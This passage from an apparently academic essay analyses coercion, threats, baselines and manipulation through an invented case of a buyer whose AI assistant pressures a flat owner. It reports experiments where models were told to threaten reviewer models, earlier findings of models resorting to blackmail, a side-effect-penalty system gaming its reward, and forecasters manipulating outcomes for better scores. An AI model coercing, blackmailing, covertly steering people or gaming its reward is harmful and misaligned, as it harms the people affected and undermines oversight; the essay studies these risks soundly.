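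Even the smaller figure may not measure the effect of threats. Of 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the other model had also argued its case. Reviewers mentioned the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences of these approval messages, but never as a reason for approving. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these tests, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98% of its runs. It is therefore unclear whether the approvals meet Nozick's sixth condition, because nobody can tell whether the reviewers gave in to avoid the harm. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them a way to back down without admitting it. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases, and in 77% they said it had no bearing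 on their decision.

The Claude models did use a punitive tool in about a quarter of their runs, nearly always to record the review as blocking a software release. Smith and colleagues call this a routine step that is ambiguously coercive at most. Baselines are meant to resolve this ambiguity. If authors normally report reviews that hold up a release, and are entitled to, the report leaves the reviewer no worse off than it should expect to be.

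In another test, two models negotiated a meeting time for their users. A model told to coerce won its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for a model told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended without any meeting, usually because the coercive model held out for more after the other side had offered a compromise.

These experiments show what models can do when told to coerce. The targets were other models, so the results provide little evidence about how people would respond. The tools also assumed a badly designed system in which the party under review can pressure the reviewer. The runs with threats continued after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so the reviewers under threat had more chances to approve. Smith and colleagues also did not control for models detecting that they were being tested. They mention earlier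 work, including Anthropic's from 2025, in which leading models resorted to blackmail in hypothetical settings, but they know of no previous study of coercion between AI agents.

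## When the influencer sets the baseline

The buyer may not need to threaten Mara if he can first make her home worse. Suppose he takes over the company that manages her building, and his assistant runs the heating and orders the repairs. Living in the flat is worth 10 to Mara (these numbers are invented too). The assistant quietly turns her heating down, which lowers the value to 4, and lets her blame the old boiler. Then it offers a price that would leave her at 6 if she sells.

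If Mara refuses, she stays at 4, where she was just before the proposal. Compared with that moment, she loses nothing by refusing, so the proposal is an offer. It is a threat compared with a world without the buyer, where she would be at 10.

Nozick's predicted baseline makes the proposal an offer, because Mara now expects a cold flat. Frankfurt's method gives either answer, depending on whether we subtract only the proposal or everything the buyer has done. A moral baseline like Wertheimer's makes the proposal a threat if Mara has a right to a warm flat, but the buyer could also make her worse off lawfully, for example by renting the flat upstairs to a drummer. Even with the baseline at 10, the case doesn't meet all of Nozick's conditions for coercion, because the assistant never tells Mara that the cold has anything to do with her refusal to sell.

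### Zimmerman's coercive offers

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, accepts that proposals like this are offers and argues that some offers coerce. He wanted to know whether an employer coerces workers who must choose between a miserable job and starvation. On his account, an offer is coercive if two conditions hold:

1. There is a feasible alternative to the person's situation before the offer, and she would strongly prefer it.
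2. The person making the offer prevents her from having it.

Both hold for Mara. A warm flat is feasible, and the buyer is what stands between her and it.

Zimmerman tests the second condition with an example of two factories on an island, both with terrible jobs. One owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and then offers him work that would keep him from starving. The other owner finds the man there and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both exploit him but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper took away his chance of a better job on the mainland. The coercer doesn't have to cause the emergency himself. If someone secretly removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat, the boat capsizes by accident, and the person who took the jacket then demands the non-swimmer's savings for an easy rescue, Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive.

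He deliberately avoids a moral baseline. He argues that if we had to settle whether capitalism is just before we could say whether it coerces workers, nobody would still care about the second question. He thinks coercion is wrong because it makes people less free, and that its victims want to avoid facing the choice at all. This fits Mara, who may really want to sell while her flat is cold, but would much rather have a warm flat and no decision to make.

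Lawrence Alexander objected in 1983 that the conditions are too easy to meet. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Zimmerman's article, explains the objection. Capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, who would surely prefer that. By keeping it, they "prevent" a feasible and better alternative, so practically every wage offer would be coercive. Zimmerman does distinguish between preventing someone from having something and merely not giving it to her. But he leaves open which of these happened when investors refused to finance workers who wanted to buy their closing steel plant, and the distinction has to settle cases like that.

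In a footnote, Zimmerman reports another difficulty, raised by an editor of the journal. A man steals a car and relies on it for years. The owner finds it, takes it back and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant job. The owner has removed him from a situation he strongly prefers, but the car was never his. Zimmerman admits he isn't sure about this case. It suggests that what counts as "preventing" someone from being in a preferred situation depends on rights, though Zimmerman may need to appeal to them less often than Wertheimer does.

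The influencer's intentions also complicate the question. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who bring a serious charge and then offer a plea bargain. One believes he can prove the charge and only later thinks of the bargain. The other has a weak case and brings the charge only to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, though he can't say whether intention always matters. If it does, an assistant that turned down the heating to save fuel, and only afterwards predicted that Mara would sell, has not coerced her.

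### Other ways to change the options

**Removing an option.** Suppose Mara has to move for work. Keeping her flat is worth 5 to her, selling to the buyer is worth 6, and selling to a rival is worth 8. The assistant finds the rival a different flat, and he withdraws. Keeping the flat is still worth 5, so a baseline based only on what happens if she doesn't sell stays the same. To reflect the change, the baseline has to be her best alternative to the buyer's offer, which has fallen from 8 to 5. Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, whereas someone whose competitors lose their stocks by chance only exploits them. By that standard the buyer comes close to coercing Mara, which seems harsh when the rival left happily.

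The assistant could add a decoy, a second offer at the same price but with payment a year later. Nobody would take it, but Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding an option clearly worse than one alternative can make people choose that alternative more often. Mara still has all her earlier options, and they are worth the same, so she is no worse off on any baseline. If decoys are objectionable, it must be because of how they affect her thinking.

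**The buyer can make refusing take more effort.** Suppose Mara can keep her flat only by attending five residents' meetings, each of which makes keeping it worth 1 less to her. Keeping it is then worth 5 instead of 10, and an offer of 6 becomes attractive. Both options leave her worse off than a baseline fixed before the meetings. However, Zimmerman also requires complying to be considerably better than refusing, and here it is better by only 1. He gives no exact threshold and is unsure even about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer. With an accurate model, the buyer can find the smallest gap that will work, so the buyer's proposals may all fall below any threshold.

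**Declining to help.** The boiler might instead break by itself, and the assistant might delay a cheap repair because the model predicts that Mara will sell within a month. Zimmerman would probably call this exploitation if the buyer were a stranger, as he does when a passer-by demands a drowning man's savings for an easy rescue. But the management company has a duty to mend the boiler, so a moral baseline handles this case better than his account does. An agent that looks after many things rarely has to break one to steer someone, because it can choose which repairs to withhold.

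### The Princeton shopping experiment

Sellers have long arranged their goods to suit themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared the effect of such arrangements with the effect of a chatbot that tries to persuade. At Princeton, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. A random fifth of the books counted as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The detection score below is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

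| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A lottery picked which fifth of the books were sponsored, so without promotion people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. No seller could shift this baseline. Placing sponsored books first on the search page had no clear effect, and doing so in the chat added at most a few percentage points. Persuasion added about 41 points. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by less than six points, which could be chance.

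The chatbots did much of this by talking down the other books. They added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and more often described the unsponsored books briefly and without enthusiasm (42 points). Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. Praise was nearly universal, so its effect is hard to estimate from the data. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the tactics at random, so these links may not be causal. But they suggest an easier method than turning down Mara's heating. If the assistant can make a flat worth 10 sound as if it were worth 4, an offer of 6 will look just as good to her, and a baseline of real outcomes won't show any loss.

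Participants could also swap their book for $1. About a third kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction and not just compliance, which seems too strong. The swap tests whether someone preferred the book to a dollar, not whether she preferred it to the book she would have picked without the chatbot. When participants learned what had happened, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. The stakes were also low, and one session about e-books is weak evidence about selling a home.

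### Baselines in AI research

AI researchers ran into the baseline problem while trying to stop systems from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so one approach reduces the system's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline:

reward for the task − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d is the distance between the two states, and β is its weight. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tried three baselines in small simulated worlds.

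The **starting-state baseline** is the world as it was when the system began. It penalises the system for changes that other people cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, some systems with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system doesn't interfere. But in another simulation, a system earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. It rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing.

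The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action. Comparing against this baseline penalises each action once, so the system has no incentive to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues found that it worked best overall, provided that the comparison also simulates the future of both worlds to catch delayed effects.

Definitions of harm need a baseline too. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. Expected harm is the average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), where U is how well off the person is. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of those who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. But half of the people the second treatment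 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1 and the first treatment's is zero.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, measure harm against a *default utility*, a level of well-being that depends on what people can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level and some alternative would have been better for her. An American waiter who gets no tip is harmed, but a waiter in a country without tipping has only missed a benefit.

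The table applies all five to Mara. Here d is how much worse off she is than in the baseline, whereas Krakovna and colleagues measure which future states the system can still reach or how much reward it could still earn. In the last column, the assistant never touches the controls but stops ordering fuel. The default action is running the building properly, and the default utility is 10.

| Baseline | Assistant turns the heating down (10 to 4) | Mara accepts the offer (4 to 6) | Assistant stops ordering fuel (10 to 4) |
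|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Inaction | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Default action | 6 | 4 for the whole plan, 0 for the offer alone | 6 |
| Default utility | 6 | 4 | 6 |

All five catch the assistant when it turns the heating down. The stepwise baseline then treats the offer as harmless, because without the offer Mara would still be at 4. If the assistant's reward for getting the flat is large enough, it can accept the penalty of 6 once, and afterwards it has no reason to turn the heating back up, even though we want it to. Versions that penalise changes in either direction make this worse, because restoring the heating would add another penalty of 6, while the offer would add only 2. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses the general conflict between penalising delayed effects and giving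 a system no reason to undo its own work.

The starting-state baseline has a simpler weakness. If the buyer installs a new assistant after the heating is down, its starting state is 4.

The last column shows a more serious problem. Both inaction baselines miss the unordered fuel, because an assistant that did nothing would not have ordered any. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw with a system driving a car on a winding road. If the system did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee inside would spill anyway, so the system receives no penalty for spilling it. When people depend more on an agent, its inaction would harm them more, so it can do more to them without a penalty.

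The definitions of harm catch the missing fuel, but only because I set their defaults that way in the table's assumptions.

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the default action, so different people could choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor's default is the standard drug, a patient who has a terrible reaction to it counts as unharmed. Richens and colleagues would compare that patient with one who got no drug. The buyer could exploit the freedom to choose a default by saying that keeping buildings cold is his standard practice.

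Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the default utility either. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm by taking the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better alternative, then subtracting the utility the person actually got. After Mara sells, her utility is 6, so the harm is 4 if the default is 10, 2 if it is 8, and zero if it is 6 or less. The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes, since the offer counts as harmful in itself only if turning the heating back up is one of them.

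Richens and colleagues think this definition counts too many cases as harm. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but under the definition the officer harmed him, because we can imagine a rescue while assuming that the first sniper still doesn't fire.

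Some later work tries to stop the party being judged from choosing the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) writes the default action into a contract, so that an operator can't later pick whichever default makes its system's effects look smallest. This would stop the buyer from declaring afterwards that 4 was normal, but not from making Mara worse off before anyone signs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare a system with one that always hands the decision to a human. A human manager would presumably have ordered fuel, so this baseline catches the case in the last column, at least while people still know how to run the building.

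Comparing options two at a time can also produce a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which avoids such cycles but can't distinguish between Richens and colleagues' two treatments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out a practical limit of the side-effect penalties, which work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require the system to observe the state of its surroundings.

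### Domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends an old idea of freedom as not being under a master. For Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces him to consider her interests. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because she does as she likes only with his permission. On this view, Mara loses freedom once the buyer can set the temperature of her home at will, even before the heating changes and while her situation is still worth 10.

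This requires no baseline, since we only have to ask what the buyer could do and who could stop him. It also applies as easily to the unordered fuel as to the heating controls. The remedy is to limit the buyer's power, for example by letting residents dismiss the management company or giving them a quick way to enforce a minimum temperature.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If the master would punish his slave for insolence, she has lost the option of being insolent without punishment, and an ordinary theory of freedom as non-interference can account for that loss. If he is certain never to punish her, they see no loss of freedom, whatever else is wrong with slavery. A predictor makes this dispute more practical, because it could estimate how likely the buyer is to turn the heating down. Pettit would answer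 that Mara still depends on the buyer's will, even if a reliable forecast shows that he will behave well.

Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), argues that Pettit's standard can't be met. Any group strong enough to restrain the buyer, such as the other residents or the public, could also join together against Mara. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, then whoever protects her from the buyer also dominates her. Pettit can say that a power people share and can contest is less arbitrary than one man's, but that makes domination a matter of degree, and we would again need some way to measure it. Pettit's account also doesn't settle whether Mara's signature is valid. She may sell her flat freely, because she wants to live near her sister, even if the company that runs her building dominates her.

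## Warnings, threats and forecasts the forecaster can make true

People usually distinguish a warning from a threat by the source of the harm. A speaker warns someone when he tells her about harm that will happen anyway if she goes ahead, and threatens her when he says he will cause the harm himself if she does, in order to change her choice. The same words can serve as either. A 2026 ethics handout on Nozick's article gives the example of a man who shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" He means that he will shoot, but the hearer has noticed a loose rock overhead and thinks he is warning her about it. She stops, but Nozick would deny that the man coerced her, because she didn't know he had threatened her.

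"You'll pay for that" is also a threat in everyday English, although it demands nothing. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a condition, as in "I will hurt you unless you sell", lets the speaker use a harm he could do to get something. Without the condition, he mostly gives the other person time to prepare.

### Would he want to do it once she had refused?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered a test for distinguishing threats from warnings. An announcement is a threat if the speaker would rather not carry it out once the hearer has refused, and a warning if he would go ahead for reasons of his own.

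Suppose again that the buyer owns the flat above Mara's. The numbers are invented, and represent what each act would be worth to him after she refused to sell.

| What he says he will do if she refuses | Worth to him if he does it | Worth to him if he doesn't | Schelling's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate his flat, with six months of drilling | +15 | 0 | Warning |
| Let his bath overflow until her ceiling comes down | −40 | 0 | Threat |

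Both acts would make Mara's home worse. He would renovate anyway, because he wants a new kitchen. But the flood would ruin his own floor and land him in court, and it can't get him her flat once she has refused.

A threatener therefore has to convince people that he will do something he won't want to do. One way is to remove his own choice. The buyer could have his assistant open the taps automatically if Mara refuses, and give up the power to stop it. "The bath will overflow if you refuse" would then be a true statement about something he can no longer prevent. Schelling's test gives the right answer only if we apply it to the moment when he gave the instruction.

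Reputation causes a similar problem. If flooding Mara's flat would frighten other owners into selling, and those sales were worth 60 to the buyer, he would gain 20 overall by carrying out the threat. His threat would then count as a warning under the test, unless we exclude what he gains from a reputation for carrying out threats.

Nozick held that a speaker is making a threat if he decides to do the harm partly because it makes refusing worse for the hearer. This covers both the automatic taps and the reputation. A buyer who would flood the flat out of pure spite is harder to classify, because he would do it even if he had never hoped to influence Mara, yet hardly anyone would say he had merely warned her.

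Nozick's main example is an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. The handout separates four versions:

- He would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing only to frighten the workers. This is a threat.
- He doesn't mind either way, but decides on closure to frighten them. This is also a threat, though Schelling's test gives no clear answer, because the employer has no preference.
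- He would really rather close than deal with a union, and he tells the workers only so that they know. This is a warning.
- He would really rather close, and says so truthfully, but he says it to influence the vote. People disagree about this one.

Nozick leans towards calling the disputed case a warning. The employer made the announcement to influence the vote, but that wasn't why he decided to close. The handout compares him with a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail, hoping to make him work. The student would fail whether or not the teacher mentioned it.

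The employer in the disputed case is also the one most like a predictor. An assistant that picks the true warning most likely to make Mara sell is steering her, but by Nozick's test it isn't threatening her, because nobody arranged the bad consequence to make her sell.

Suppose the assistant invents a warning that the pipes are about to burst, or bluffs that the buyer will flood the flat when he has no intention of doing so. No flood is coming in either case, and Mara may sell for the same price. But Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning, and wrongful in a different way. He uses the comparison against Mitchell Berman, who traces the wrong of threatening to the wrong of the act threatened. One plausible reason for the difference is that a bluff also makes Mara think somebody is prepared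 to hurt her to get his way, whereas after a false warning she could still ask the buyer to help with the pipes.

### When an employer predicts closure

American labour law has had to draw this line for employers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969). The relevant part concerns the Sinclair Company, a wire maker in Holyoke, Massachusetts. In 1965, 11 of its 14 journeyman wire weavers signed cards asking the Teamsters union to represent them, and the company's president campaigned against the union until the vote.

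He told the workers that a long strike in 1952 had almost ruined the company and that its finances were still shaky. He said another strike could close the plant, and that at their age they might not find other work. One pamphlet listed local companies that unions had supposedly put out of business, with a cartoon of someone preparing a grave for Sinclair. The union lost the election, seven votes to six. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, set the result aside and ordered the company to bargain with the union.

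The president had chosen his words carefully. Lawrence Wallace, the Board's lawyer, conceded before the U.S. Supreme Court that this employer had not made a blatant threat. But he argued that the law doesn't require a threat to use particular words, and that a threat can be spread over several messages.

Sinclair claimed that the campaign was free speech. The Court agreed that an employer may give his opinion of unions and even predict what a union would do to his business. But the prediction must either describe consequences that are outside his control and demonstrably probable, or report a decision to close that management has already made. If he implies that he may or may not act, as he pleases and for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, his statement is an unprotected threat of retaliation.

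An employer's prediction isn't protected just because he sincerely believes it. Sinclair's president may have believed what he said, but he had no evidence that the union would need to strike, since it hadn't yet made any demands. The company also admitted that it had no basis for blaming unions for the other closures. The Court added that workers depend on their employer for a living, so they pick up hints that a listener with less at stake might ignore. It upheld the Board's order.

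Later that year, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1969) read *Gissel* as describing two different faults. One is an employer suggesting that he will deliberately inflict unnecessary consequences, which is a threat of retaliation. The other is an employer describing something outside his control as likely when he has no objective evidence for it, which the appeals court called improper but not retaliatory.

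Whether the speaker controls the outcome affects what listeners learn from a forecast. Workers can check a forecast of closure against the accounts if the plant's survival depends on orders and prices. If it depends on the president's wishes, they learn only what he is willing to do to them, and he could decide otherwise. There is also some evidence that the fear of closure lasts. In a study the Court cited, unions won only 29% of repeat elections after threats to close or move a plant, compared with 75% after threats to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union. The study covered only 267 repeat elections of all kinds, and the workplaces may have differed in other ways.

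The permission to report "a decision already made" is too broad. Read literally, it protects Nozick's first employer, who, to frighten his workers, firmly decides in advance to close. It also seems to protect the buyer whose assistant will open the taps automatically, so the legal test would need to depend on why he made the decision.

A predictor can also meet a demand for evidence by citing the results of its own side's conduct. Suppose the buyer's company manages Mara's building, and the assistant tells her that owners who refused his offers had three more leaks than other owners in the following year. The repair records prove the figure is correct. But the company decides whose pipes to mend, so it produced this result and can produce it again. By the Court's reasoning, statistics about what a speaker usually does to people who refuse him shouldn't count as evidence of something outside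 his control.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The employer and the buyer can make their forecasts come true by what they do afterwards. Sometimes publishing the forecast is enough. A newspaper that predicts a bank will fail may frighten the bank's customers into withdrawing their money, which causes the bank to fail.

Let *p* be the published forecast and *r(p)* the frequency that results once people have reacted to it. A forecast is accurate when *r(p) = p*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether such a forecast exists for elections, where some voters join the side that seems to be winning (a bandwagon effect) and others pity the side that seems to be losing. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is *r(p)* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. She gets 50% if the forecast is 40%, and 70% if the forecast is 80%. If the forecast is 60%, she gets 60%, so the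 forecast is accurate.

Simon showed that an accurate forecast always exists if voters' reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. When the forecast is a single number, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so the error must pass through zero somewhere between them. In the same year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about published price forecasts. They argued that a forecaster who could predict correctly in private, and who knew how people would react, could normally find a correct public forecast as well. They were answering the claim that social science can't make correct public predictions because people react to them.

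The argument guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a bank for which the chance of a run is

*r(p)* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, but only 10% and 90% tend to hold. The 60% forecast is unstable because any small departure from it tends to grow. For example, a forecast of 80% leads to a run 82% of the time, and publishing 82% would raise the chance again.

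Suppose the owners in Mara's building react like the bank's customers. They want to stay if their neighbours do, but nobody wants to be the last owner in a half-empty block. The assistant publishes the chance that the whole block will be sold within a year. Either 10% or 90% would be accurate once published, because the owners would relax if they saw the low figure and hurry to sell if they saw the high one.

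Either forecast would be honest, so the forecaster has to choose between them. The buyer wants the block, so his assistant publishes 90%. An auditor who compared the assistant's forecasts with the results would find them perfectly calibrated. The assistant hasn't threatened Mara either, since nobody plans to do anything to her if she stays. But it is steering her, because it would have published 10% for a client who wanted everyone to stay. The sale also isn't beyond the speaker's control in the sense that mattered in *Gissel*.

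The assistant could instead tell the owners that both numbers are accurate and that the result depends on which one people come to expect. That seems much fairer, but the formula for *r(p)* covers only the publication of a single number, so it doesn't predict how owners would react to this message.

### Whether scoring rules reward honest forecasts

One could try to remove the assistant's interest in the sale by rewarding it only for good forecasts. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points according to her forecast and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if reporting what she believes gives her the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a lower one. The −ln(*p*) measure used to score Centaur is a strictly proper rule with the sign reversed, and essentially the same measure is also used to train language models.

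These rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to situations where the forecaster can influence the event.

The quadratic rule, which is also strictly proper, shows what goes wrong. The score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. Applied to Oesterheld and colleagues' bank, it gives these expected scores:

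| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The two forecasts that tend to hold earn the same score, so a forecaster restricted to accurate reports would have no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. But she can score higher by exaggerating. Her best report is a 100% chance of a run, which is slightly inaccurate but makes a run more likely, and nearly certain events are easier to score well on. She therefore causes the bank to fail for a slightly better score, even though she wishes it no harm.

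Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast can score better than the only accurate one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy models with random reactions, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

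*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts. It also presents a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in its model, which covers only yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of reaction to forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that, for yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, some scoring rule will bring the best report as close to accurate as we like. Such rules are hard to use because they penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than equal errors at others. An AI trained on one might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, every proper rule leaves at least a certain error for some reactions to the forecast, and this minimum grows with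 the forecaster's influence.

A scoring rule that produced accurate reports still wouldn't make the forecaster neutral about the outcome. On yes-or-no questions, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest at some intermediate probability and rises on either side, so she will prefer the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts. In Mara's building, the assistant could therefore favor everybody leaving, even if nobody had told it to.

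Another approach is to stop the forecaster from considering her own influence. She treats the outcome as fixed, finds the best forecast for it, sees how people react and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast *performatively stable* if this process would leave it unchanged. In Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI trained this way could be safer, since it doesn't select among accurate forecasts to serve a goal.

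Which self-fulfilling forecast the forecaster reaches still depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a forecaster who keeps updating will end up at 10% after starting below 60%, or at 90% after starting above it. The starting point may be an accident, but whoever sets up the system could also choose it deliberately, and that choice would be hard to see because each update in training would be an honest correction.

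Some earlier researchers wanted to remove the forecast's influence, for example by asking the AI what would happen in a world that its forecast couldn't affect. The bank's customers would then learn how likely a run would be if no forecast were published. That question is well defined, and the forecaster can't gain from frightening anyone. But once the newspaper prints the answer, the actual chance of a run on their bank may be different.

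### The contrary chooser

When several forecasts would be accurate, the forecaster can choose among them, but for some people no announced forecast would be accurate. Suppose Mara dislikes being predictable and always does the opposite of what anyone tells her she will do. She keeps the flat if the assistant announces a chance of selling of 50% or more, and sells if it announces less. Every announcement is wrong, because *r(p)* jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling *p*. Simon's argument fails because of this jump. If she merely became less likely to sell as the forecast rose, with *r(p)* = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

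A simple, deterministic lamp can do the opposite of what is predicted, just as this Mara does, if an engineer wires it to light up whenever someone enters the prediction "dark" and to stay off whenever someone enters "light". So doing the opposite doesn't show that people like her have a freedom that no predictor can capture. Anybody who keeps his prediction to himself can predict the lamp correctly every time. Somebody who knows what the assistant has told Mara can also predict her correctly every time, as long as he doesn't tell her his own forecast. The scientists who predicted Jill's votes in Nahmias and Thompson's story didn't tell her what they expected either.

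In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven made the stronger claim that a contrary person could defeat even a secret prediction if she had the predictor's information, because she could work out the prediction herself and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that this requires both the person and the predictor to have time to finish their calculations, and that Scriven had given no reason to think they always could. The person has to complete the predictor's calculation before she acts, and the predictor has to complete a calculation that includes hers. Their reply seems right, and Mara would have little hope of carrying out Scriven's plan against a system that computes far faster than she does.

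The contrary chooser therefore shows a limit on what a predictor can truthfully tell a person about her own choice, but not how well the predictor can know that choice. She can still be steered. If the assistant wants Mara to sell and knows that she is contrary, it can announce that she never will. She then signs, as the assistant privately predicted, and its public forecast turns out to be false. A rule requiring predictors to announce only accurate forecasts would prevent this trick, but it would still let the assistant announce the 90% forecast to the whole building.

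## What makes an influence manipulative

The assistant sent Mara a true report on an evening when she was anxious. If this was wrong, theories of coercion can't explain why, because nobody threatened her. Manipulation is the obvious name for it, but philosophers have several rival accounts of manipulation, which lead to different conclusions about this case.

### Bypassing reason

The most popular idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal messages would literally do this if they worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly any everyday manipulation would fit this definition, because people do think about the guilt trips and nagging they give in to.

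Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a less demanding version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers gaslighting and framing tricks. It also covers Mara's case, since she knows she has read a report but not that anyone chose the timing. But it leaves out a teenager who nags for a phone, because the teenager hides nothing. And if the assistant disclosed that it was writing now because Mara worries at this time of day, the influence would no longer be hidden, but she might still be too anxious to think clearly.

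Another view is that any influence that doesn't work through reasons is manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, objects that smiling at a clerk would then count as manipulation. He also discusses a case from Moti Gorin in which the victim reasons perfectly well. James will inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes in God and thinks life would be worthless otherwise. James gives Jacques the best arguments he can find for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does.

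### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that manipulators lead their victims astray, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous enough to murder his wife. Noggle thinks there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. He thinks manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of such norms. Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest.

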